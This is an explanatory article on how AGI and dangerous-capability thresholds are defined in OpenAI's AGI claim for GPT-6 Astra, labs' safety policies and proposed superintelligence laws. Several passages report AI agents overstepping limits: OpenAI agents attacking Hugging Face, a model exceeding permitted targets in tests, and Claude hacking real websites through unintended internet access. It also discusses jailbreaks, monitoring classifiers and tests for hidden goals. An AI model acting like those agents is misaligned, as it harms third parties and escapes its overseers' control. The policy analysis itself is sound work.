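OpenAI's launch table is less fair. It compares Astra's 99.9% in the setup with OpenAI's features to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the standard setup. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, which is still a very large improvement.

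The comparison with people is also narrower than it sounds, because it measures only the number of moves, in games where the rules never change and every puzzle has a definite solution. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set its human baseline for each level at the median number of moves among those who finished it. Astra used fewer moves than this baseline on 96% of levels, which is more impressive because the baseline excludes people who didn't finish.

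ARC Prize gives this limited scope as a reason for not calling Astra AGI. The real world is much more complicated and open-ended than the games.

### How Astra does at paid work

ARC-AGI-3 has little to do with the charter's definition of AGI, which is about economically valuable work. OpenAI's launch tables include several tests that are more relevant to that definition.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
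|---|---|---|
| Data science tasks (internal) | 30.5% | 40.9% |
| Design tasks (internal) | 47.4% | 50.0% |
| Agents' Last Exam (computer use) | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| Database migration (internal) | 42.7% | 63.9% |

Astra also scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, the test of professional workflows. These results fit badly with OpenAI's description of a model that handles "the most demanding professional work" with unmatched accuracy and judgment. They are much lower than its near-perfect scores in mathematics and on puzzle games.

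Without human results for comparison, though, they don't show whether Astra meets the charter's definition. To find out, somebody would have to give the same jobs to Astra and to people who do them for a living, across a large part of the economy.

The tests also leave out physical work. If the economic value of that work counts, Astra might not meet the "most" requirement, however good it became at desk jobs.

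### Which parts of the claim can anyone check?

Aguilera Briones published a method for judging AGI claims in June 2026, three months before the launch. It rates a definition as low, partial or high on each of five criteria. The charter's definition gets "partial" on all five.

| Criterion | What it asks | Problem with the charter's definition, according to Aguilera Briones |
|---|---|---|
| Testability | Could competent people agree on the result of a test? | The measurement would be enormous and open to dispute |
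| Generality | Does the definition fix a broad range of tasks in advance? | Whoever applies it selects the occupations |
| Autonomy | Does it specify how independently the system must work? | It implies a position but doesn't state one precisely |
| Comparison | Which people must the system beat, and under what conditions? | It leaves quality, supervision, cost and time open |
| Stability | Will the same rule mean the same thing later? | Nothing fixes how to treat changes in the job market |

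The rating for autonomy may be a little harsh, since the charter says "highly autonomous", but that phrase doesn't settle whether Astra qualifies. Astra can work on a long task while it waits for answers to its questions, but OpenAI designed it to stop and wait for the user before consequential decisions. That is sensible in a product, though people could reasonably disagree about whether it makes the model less autonomous.

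By the criteria, some parts of Brockman's claim are much easier to check than others. Anyone can look up Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, which an outside organization measured, and mathematicians can read its proofs about prime numbers, which OpenAI published. Somebody could also, in principle, check whether Astra outperforms humans at a particular job by choosing the workers and paying for the comparison. Checking whether it does so at *most* valuable work would also require a list of jobs and a way to weight them, which OpenAI hasn't provided, and nobody can check whether the world has entered an "AGI era".

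Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney raised a related objection, telling Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. The same model could therefore meet the charter's definition in one country but not in another, or stop meeting it if wages change.

Aguilera Briones also asks who wrote a definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can verify or appeal it, and who can change the definition. OpenAI wrote the charter's definition and can revise it. Its president made the claim about the company's own product while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Walsh thinks OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Aguilera Briones says an interest in the verdict doesn't make a claim false, but it is a good reason to want an outside check. The expert panel in the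 Microsoft contract would have provided one, but the companies had abolished it in April.

A definition that did well on all these criteria still might not be a good trigger for action. Aguilera Briones designed the method for settling whether a claim is true, and notes that a definition meant to start protective action early should tolerate more false alarms. A panel that took a year to reach a careful verdict on Astra would be judging the claim well, but its verdict would come far too late if the model could already help people attack computer networks.

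### What followed from the announcement

Brockman's claim had no legal effect. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the US government review Brockman mentioned is voluntary and doesn't amount to approval, and that Europe requires no check before release. OpenAI slowed the release and restricted some of Astra's abilities because of the model's skill at cyberattacks. It made those decisions under a separate safety policy, before Brockman spoke.

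The main practical response to the term "AGI" seems to have been advice. Forrester told its clients to write "competent AGI" on the whiteboard instead of "frontier model" and see whether their plans changed. That might be useful for a company that hasn't thought much about AI, but changing the name doesn't change what the model can do.

The charter also does not require OpenAI to take any specific step if it builds AGI itself. In that case, it contains only a general commitment to use OpenAI's influence for the benefit of all. Its promise to stop competing applies only when another project gets close to AGI first.

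## Lab safety policies that set thresholds by domain

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra under a voluntary safety policy, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar ones. Each company lists a few kinds of dangerous ability, sets a threshold for each, and describes the precautions it will take when a model reaches it. The thresholds don't depend on whether anyone considers the model AGI, so a model that can break into computer networks can trigger precautions against hacking even if it fails at most office work.

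### Thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. An AI reaches the lower one if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to get and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic responds with classifiers (separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the classifiers, and protection for the model's weights.

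Anthropic first introduced these measures in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, before it had established that the model needed them. Its policy at the time, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), required the company to act as though a model had crossed a threshold if it couldn't show that the model was far enough below it. That same spring, a slightly older Claude model was selling metal cubes at a loss in the company's shop, but Anthropic could restrict advice on weapons without waiting for Claude to become good at business.

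An AI reaches the higher threshold, which covers new weapons, if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. This is almost the opposite of a weakest-link criterion, because the team can do the rest of the work itself and a weakness in the AI matters only if the team can't make up for it.

For cyberattacks, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. In the April 2025 version, a model with suitable tools reaches Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal.

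Google DeepMind has similar thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework sets them for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research. When a model reaches a level, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model widely. One level describes an AI that can fully automate the work of "any team" of Google researchers who improve AI, at a comparable cost. "Any" is as ambiguous here as it is in AGI definitions. It could mean just one team, in which case a fairly narrow system could qualify, or every team, in which case an AI would not qualify until it could automate the team that is hardest to replace.

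| Domain | Whose threshold | What the AI can do | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Anthropic, July 2026 | significantly help people with basic technical training get and use a catastrophic weapon | screens conversations, controls access and protects the weights |
| Cyberattacks | OpenAI, April 2025 (Critical) | find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems unaided | halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
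| AI research | Anthropic, July 2026 | replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or double the pace of AI progress | logs and monitors AI development, and researches stronger security |

### How OpenAI handled a Critical model

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI stated that the model "meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity". It had tested Astra without the safeguards that apply to ordinary users. Astra scored 39% in the test on recent software flaws, compared with 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In assessments led by outside and in-house experts, it used unknown flaws to run its own code in browsers with strong defenses, and found ways to gain extra privileges on well-defended operating systems.

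OpenAI released Astra first to a limited set of organizations, then to paying users over the following days. The released version helps people review and repair code but refuses to write demonstration attacks for software flaws. OpenAI also made the model harder to jailbreak (trick into ignoring its restrictions) and added classifiers that monitor its reasoning and actions and stop activity that looks unauthorized. After its agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task goes beyond its permitted targets. Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

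Astra still scored low on office work at the time, so a trigger that required it to do every office task well would not have gone off.

The response was milder than the 2025 version suggests, though. That version called for halting development at the Critical level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's launch announcement describes the safeguards without explaining how they meet a Critical standard, and refers readers to the system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model. The company also planned to relax some restrictions for defenders within weeks. This is reasonable if the users are in fact defenders, who need to test attacks to fix flaws, but it makes safety depend partly on how well OpenAI checks who they are.

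### Replacing one junior researcher

Anthropic set a threshold for helping with AI research, even though such help isn't harmful in the way that helping with a weapon is. Its reason was that faster AI research could bring every other dangerous ability sooner, perhaps before anyone was ready.

In the 2025 policy, an AI reached this threshold when it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic would then have to protect the model's weights against theft by criminals and other non-state attackers. It would also have to explain in writing the risks of the model pursuing unintended goals, and how Anthropic had reduced those risks.

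This is a weakest-link criterion within a single domain. Because of the word "fully", an AI that does everything in the job except one indispensable part doesn't meet it. A junior researcher writes code and runs experiments, but also decides what to try next, notices when a result looks wrong and works out what colleagues need. Two other terms make the criterion easier to meet, since "entry-level" lowers the human baseline and "remote-only" excludes physical work.

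AI could speed up research enormously before that happened. Suppose AI takes over a share p of a researcher's working hours and does that part in almost no time. The researcher can then finish

1/(1 − p)

times as much work as before. At p = 0.8 that is five times as much, and at p = 0.9 it is ten times. Checking the AI's work and waiting for experiments would reduce these figures, but the threshold would remain unmet in both cases.

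### How Anthropic ruled it out

At first Anthropic had an easy way to show that a model was below the threshold. The company considered full automation of a researcher ruled out if the model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. This test works only while models fail it, because a model that passes might be close to replacing a researcher or still far away.

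In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and involved more subjective judgment than it would like. The Opus 4.6 system card relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought that three months of improvements to the model's tools and surrounding software could make it a replacement for an entry-level researcher. They thought it fell short at managing vague, week-long tasks and weighing the company's priorities, so these tasks kept it below the threshold. The same employees estimated a median gain of 100% in their own productivity, or twice as much work done.

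A survey of 16 people provides limited evidence. If one employee in six had believed that Claude could do the job, a random sample of 16 would have missed all of them about 5% of the time. Self-reported productivity is also unreliable. A thread quoted in *wunan's shortform* on LessWrong discusses a Claude system card with a median self-reported uplift of 2 among heavy users and a mean above 3. The thread's writer suspected that the numbers were inflated.

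In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report. METR thought the results were weak evidence about the level of risk because of the sample size, the framing and coarseness of the questions, and earlier research on how badly people judge AI's effect on their work. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of a substantial speed-up before full automation. So Anthropic could be wrong about the danger even if Claude was unable to replace a junior researcher.

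### From replacing people to doubling progress

Two weeks after the statement about Opus 4.6, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. It made the pace of progress, previously a separate and higher threshold, central to the AI research threshold, and removed the reference to an entry-level researcher. Anthropic then revised the new wording twice in five months.

| Version | AI research threshold | Reason for the change |
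|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | fully automate a junior researcher, with a higher threshold for "dramatic acceleration" | to separate two levels of risk |
| February 2026 | "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | part of a complete rewrite |
| April 2026 | double the pace of overall AI progress, not just researchers' productivity | readers found the February wording unclear |
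| July 2026 | the same, but AI that merely keeps progress from slowing doesn't count | to capture the start of rapid self-improvement |

The July version gives two ways to cross the threshold. One is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost. This is still a weakest-link criterion, but a much stricter one than before, because the models have to replace both beginners and the best senior researchers.

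The other way is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress. The pace must be twice what the company would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest it ever sustained without such help. Automated research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must point to even greater acceleration.

Because either is enough, the threshold's date is the earlier of the two:

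T = min(T_replace, T_pace).

T_replace still depends on the last task that AI masters, but it can no longer delay the trigger if progress doubles first.

The July revision shows that whether a speedup counts depends on the baseline. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its old pace because good ideas were getting harder to find, but AI systems doing research kept it at the old pace. Progress would then be twice as fast as without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this shouldn't count, because the slowdown could go on canceling out the help from AI. This makes sense for a threshold about runaway progress. It is less reassuring as a safeguard against AI that might sabotage the research it does, since people would depend on AI just as heavily.

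### What a doubling means for researchers

Doubling the pace of AI progress is much harder than doubling the number of experiments. In Anthropic's example, a company triples its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a ninefold gain in "effective scale". Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a single year.

If computing power still only triples in a year, algorithms have to become 81/3 = 27 times as efficient. Since 27 = 3³, that is three years' worth of progress in one. So if the whole speed-up comes from better algorithms, algorithmic progress has to triple for overall progress to double.

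Cotra takes the calculation a step further. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so suppose that the pace of discovery R depends equally on research labor L and on the computing power available for experiments K:

R ∝ √(L × K).

If K stays the same, tripling R requires nine times as much labor. Cotra also allows for a smaller speed-up in algorithms, which gives a range of roughly four to nine times. Because faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, Cotra guesses the figure is now about 10. This is close to the roughly twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff informally report from internal models.

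The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the square root is an assumption and self-reports of this kind have a poor record. But the calculation does show that AI would have to make researchers far faster to double the pace of progress, and that models could do this while still being unable to replace all of them.

### Crossing the threshold

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered models up to July 15. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

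After reading the private version of the report, METR's evaluators agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold in July. They calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, still leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July.

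Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter. METR's broader assessment of Anthropic, published with the review on November 5 and summarized in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), shows this. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. Its main estimate was that the pace had doubled, but the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

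METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. This concern is legitimate, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could make the problem worse. But the redactions also mean that the public has to trust a small group of evaluators on whether one of the most important thresholds in AI policy has been met.

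Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and it made its official announcements in securities filings. On November 2 it warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's report and concluded on November 6 that Anthropic had already met it. On November 10 Anthropic stated that it had made the same determination, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current models.

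One day earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 with a system card that says the company doesn't consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. The system card also says Mythos 5.2 doesn't seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers.

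In November 2026, Anthropic crossed its AI research threshold even though AI still couldn't do the whole job. It would not have crossed the threshold if full replacement had been the only way to do so.

Using expected progress has an advantage here, because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind them has happened. Anthropic admitted in its filing that it had identified an earlier acceleration only afterward. But a forecast is even harder to check than a measurement. Anthropic didn't disclose which future models it had in mind or how fast it expected them to arrive, and forecasts were among the material it had kept METR from publishing.

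### What Anthropic then had to do

The policy doesn't require a pause once the threshold is met. Anthropic plans instead to do the following:

- keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behavior, by people or by AI systems
- complete ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- test its models systematically for hidden goals and other signs of misalignment, partly by examining their internal workings
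- become better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders in its established reward programs put together
- publish its progress in risk reports that at least one independent expert reviews

Some of this had started long before the November determination. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, for example. After the determination, it said it was still evaluating the implications and would publish more.

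For a "dramatic acceleration", the 2025 policy required, at a minimum, security strong enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing the weights. The current policy includes similar security only in its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. Anthropic can cross the current threshold before full automation, but doing so commits the company to less than the 2025 policy did.

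Anthropic has made two conditional promises that could still lead to a delay. Under the first, it will delay development if it has or will soon have a model that crosses the threshold, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and has no strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic probably can't show that it has such a lead, because OpenAI has its own automated research intern. The second promise applies if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic would then have to match their precautions, and delay development until it had.

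Both promises, and the strictest rule on outside review, apply to "highly capable" models, which are those Anthropic concludes have crossed the AI research threshold. But Anthropic based its November determination on the company's expected progress and doesn't think Mythos 5.2 has crossed the threshold, so it is unclear whether any existing model counts as highly capable. The ambiguity arises because the threshold is tied to a trend, while some of the obligations are tied to a model. Anthropic could remove it by stating that the obligations start as soon as it makes a determination about either a model or the company's progress.

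### Companies judge and revise their own thresholds

In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped this promise in the February 2026 rewrite. An executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports.

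Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose the ability to do useful safety research. This could well be true, but Anthropic knew it had competitors in 2023, and people make commitments in advance because keeping them may be difficult later. A promise that lapses whenever rivals are moving fast is unlikely to apply when it would matter most.

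Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, no longer takes the thresholds literally. He expects the company to change or work around a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act as though an obviously dangerous model had crossed even if it technically falls short. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far. But he objects that companies in a hurry to release a model will always find reasons why a crossing shouldn't count, so he thinks they should sometimes honor a threshold even when they believe it is wrong.

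Some revisions improve a policy. Replacing the junior-researcher threshold with one based on the pace of progress fixed a serious flaw, and METR had criticized Anthropic for neglecting this kind of acceleration. But the company decides by itself which revisions are improvements. Anthropic's board approves changes in consultation with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest. The trust can also demand an outside review of a risk report, but Mowshowitz notes that it didn't do so in August.

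A company can also announce a precaution and then fail to carry it out. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that are supposed to block help with chemical and biological weapons. The threshold had worked as intended, but the protection behind it was incomplete, and Anthropic hadn't noticed earlier.

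### When the tests run out

Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research had saturated by August, so they could no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. The company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence than before, according to ai.rud.is. On a separate test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, an unreleased model scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5, according to Mowshowitz. Such a score can show improvement, but it isn't obvious what score would mean that a model could take over the job.

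METR is also finding abilities relevant to AI research "getting harder to measure", to quote the title of Kinniment and colleagues' November update. It had to build a harder set of tasks to keep up. Each new set costs more than the last because it requires paying skilled people to spend days on every task. Models now usually match or beat those people on METR's coding and optimization tasks, and once they do, a comparison with human testers can show that the models are better but not by how much.

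Testers can show that an AI doesn't meet an all-tasks definition by finding one failure, which is usually easy. Checking a domain threshold is harder because it requires measuring the AI's strongest abilities, and tests of those are the first to saturate, meaning that models get nearly full marks. Saturation could also make a company underestimate the pace of progress if it relies on an index of benchmark scores. Further improvement barely changes scores that are already near the maximum, so progress can seem to slow down just as it speeds up. The company can avoid this by adding harder tests before the old ones saturate.

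When tests can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold, companies can take precautions anyway, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 and biology. That was practical because classifiers interfere with few ordinary conversations. A pause would be much more disruptive, so a company would have far more reason to insist on proof that a model had crossed a threshold that called for one.

### Dangers that aren't on the list

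Domain thresholds don't cover dangers that their writers left out. For example, OpenAI has thresholds for cyberattacks and Anthropic doesn't. In 2025 Anthropic said it would keep assessing cyberattacks, because it wasn't yet clear where a threshold should be or what it should require, and would add one in a later version if necessary. Its July 2026 policy still has no cyber threshold, so if Anthropic had built Astra, the model's hacking ability alone would not have crossed any of the policy's thresholds.

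Anthropic can still restrict a model for reasons that aren't in the policy. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the policy leaves out cyberattacks, though he understands the argument that they may not be catastrophic enough by themselves. He points to an evaluation in which Claude had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed its old evaluations after the trouble at OpenAI.

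The 2025 policy also left out highly persuasive AI, because Anthropic thought people didn't yet understand the ability well enough to make commitments about it. The same will be true of most new dangers at first, and by the time people understand an ability well enough to set a good threshold for it, models may already have it.

A general measure of ability is a poor trigger for specific safeguards, but it is useful for deciding when to look for dangers that no threshold covers. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to start a comprehensive assessment whenever a model improved enough on automated tests of risky abilities, or after six months of accumulated improvements. Those assessments looked for dangers the policy already listed. A company could use the same kind of schedule to have outside experts look for abilities that its thresholds don't cover, and then decide whether to add a threshold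 before releasing the model.

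## Laws and petitions that define the AI they would restrict

Because a company can't rewrite a law as it can its own safety policy, drafters must state which AI they mean in words that a court could apply. Some have defined it by how much of human thinking it can match, others by the computing power used to train it or by a particular kind of harm. The choice matters a great deal for an uneven system, such as one that beats everyone at mathematics, coding and hacking and is adequate at most desk work, but can't run a small shop for a month.

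### A petition against superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is an October 2025 petition with more than 70,000 signatures. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely and controllably.

The call doesn't define superintelligence, but a paragraph of context above it mentions AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is very close to an all-tasks definition, and its human baseline is as high as possible, since the AI has to beat the best person at each task. The imaginary system isn't superintelligent by this standard, because it fails at running a shop, which is mostly cognitive work, and is only adequate at desk work.

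The institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, sets the lower bar of "outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". An AI that did worse than people at 40% of cognitive tasks could be superintelligent by the press release's definition but not by the petition's.

A prohibition on development should apply before the system is finished, so nobody would have to wait until it could do every task. But a regulator would have to decide which work counts as developing superintelligence. A company training an AI to program better might be working toward superintelligence or might only want a better programming tool. The context paragraph mentions that many leading companies have superintelligence as a stated goal, but that would be a weak legal test because a company can change its stated goal without changing what it trains.

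The petition is meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, which is close to what Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm does. Its short, loose wording suits that purpose well, though officials couldn't enforce it as written.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote a much more detailed definition into the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Under the bill, artificial superintelligence is AI that has, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", all of these characteristics:

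- it can work "autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time in open-ended environments", in pursuit of broad objectives
- it can equal or surpass people's cognitive abilities "across most domains or tasks", including decision-making, learning and adaptive behavior
- it could potentially change or improve itself in ways that might plausibly escape human control, posing "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity"

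The imaginary system could fail at running the shop and still meet the second condition, which requires only "most" tasks. But it would probably fail the first, because running a shop for a month is the kind of long, open-ended work the senators describe. Together the three conditions work as a weakest-link criterion, even though none requires every task.

The word "including" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the AI must match people at learning in particular, or only that learning tasks count towards "most". On the first reading, a model that forgets everything at the end of a session isn't superintelligent, whatever else it can do. But under the phrase about easy modification, the model may already qualify if a file of notes would make up for its bad memory.

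Little depends on any of this, because the bill's duties apply to a different category, "advanced" AI systems, which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). Their developers would have to join a testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. Anyone who released a system without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

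The bill would cover the imaginary system if its training used enough computing power. It doesn't prohibit building the system, but the duties can begin before training starts, since they also apply to a developer who is "taking steps to initiate a training run".

The definition of superintelligence matters mainly for planning. The department would have to draft options for government control, including possible nationalization, if superintelligence "seems likely to arise". Because this is a forecast, the work could start while AI still failed some of the definition's conditions. The bill doesn't specify how likely or how soon, but this is a minor flaw when the only immediate consequence is that officials write a plan. A false alarm would do little harm, so the planning clause is a sensible use for a broad definition.

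MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) called the bill "an exciting step" with a few small issues, and welcomed the situational awareness it would give the government.

### A ban with a lower bar

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to make superintelligence illegal. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions, and an AI that meets either one counts as superintelligence. The first uses nearly the same words as Hawley and Blumenthal's second condition, but replaces "most domains or tasks" with "a broad range of domains or tasks". It omits their conditions about long, autonomous work and self-improvement.

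The imaginary system would almost certainly be illegal under this wording, and some models already on sale might be too. GPT-6 Astra matches or beats people at mathematics, much programming and unfamiliar puzzle games, and a prosecutor could argue that these make up a broad range. The difference between "most" and "a broad range" could matter a great deal, because the penalties are up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

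Sanders and Casar probably don't mean to outlaw existing models this way. Their bill separately pauses advanced AI development until a new federal agency sets safety rules, and it directs the agency to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks. Neither provision would be much needed if the ban already covered every leading model. But a court would have to weigh that inference against the ban's literal wording.

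The other definition covers AI with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". It is tied to a harm, so whether the AI can run a shop matters only if taking over requires similar skills. This definition may add little in practice, since an AI that could disempower humanity would very probably have matched people across a broad range of tasks long before.

Sanders had tried a different approach in March, with a draft that quotes the Statement on Superintelligence but would impose a moratorium on new AI data centers instead of restricting an ability (U.S. Senate, 2026). Inspectors can see whether a company is building a data center without having to settle what counts as intelligence. But such a moratorium would also stop harmless computing, and it wouldn't affect what companies do in existing data centers.

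### Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates general-purpose AI models. To count as one, a model must be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". The definition requires competence at many tasks, not superiority at nearly all of them, and it doesn't compare AI with people. Leading language models have met it for years.

The strictest duties, such as testing for serious risks and reporting incidents, apply to models with "systemic risk". A model is in this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition compares models with other AI, so it doesn't need to specify which humans to compare them with. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A company can argue that its model is an exception,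 and the European Commission can add a model that used fewer.

A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will cross it, so notice can come before training ends. However, the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so it is less clear how far the Act applies to a powerful model that a company does not release.

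California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, combines generality with a higher computing threshold. It defines a "frontier model" as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including later fine-tuning, and that is "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they set thresholds for abilities that could cause a catastrophe. The companies choose the details of those thresholds. The law doesn't prohibit developing or releasing a frontier model.

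The approach has spread beyond California. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with newer ones in New York and Illinois, which also cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus in the United States and abroad on publishing safety frameworks.

| Text | Ability required | Is the imaginary system covered? | What the definition leads to |
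|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | beat all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | no | a ban on development |
| Hawley–Blumenthal, "superintelligence" | match humans at most tasks, and two other conditions | probably not | plans for government control |
| Sanders–Casar, first definition | match humans across a broad range of tasks | almost certainly | a ban on development and release |
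| EU AI Act | competence at a wide range of tasks | yes | documentation, with stricter duties for systemic risk |
| SB 53 | adaptable to a wide range of tasks | yes, above 10²⁶ operations | a published safety framework, if the developer is large |

### What computing power catches and misses

The great advantage of a computing threshold is that a developer can apply it before the model exists. Training a language model on text takes roughly

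C = 6ND

operations, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each piece of text and D is the number of pieces. A model with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion pieces of text would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is over the California line. Nobody has to know whether the finished model will be good at hacking or at nothing in particular.

Hawley and Blumenthal's definition of an advanced system doesn't mention generality, so it would cover a harmless weather model that used enough computing power. The European and Californian definitions exclude such models by requiring a wide range of tasks. But that requirement also excludes dangerous narrow systems, such as a model trained only on genetic sequences, even if it became extremely good at designing viruses.

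Governor Gavin Newsom made a version of this objection in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill that also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. He warned that smaller, specialized models might become as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the same threshold but partly addresses his objection. Its findings acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and require new legislation, and the law requires a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027. SB 53 also requires much less of developers than SB 1047 did, so a badly placed threshold does less damage.

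Better algorithms make a fixed compute threshold less useful over time. Suppose algorithms triple in efficiency each year, as in Anthropic's example. Matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations would then require 10²⁶/3ᵗ operations after t years. This falls below 10²⁵ after about 2.1 years, so a developer could then build an equally capable model without reaching even the European threshold. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would let the Energy Secretary propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it.

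Newsom objected that computing thresholds miss dangerous models. Critics don't appear to have objected that the superintelligence definitions might likewise miss a dangerous system because it is bad at ordinary things, and the drafters haven't publicly addressed this possibility.

### The federal proposals of late 2026

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three newer proposals in Congress: the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. The government would block a model because of the danger it posed, not because it had reached some general human level.

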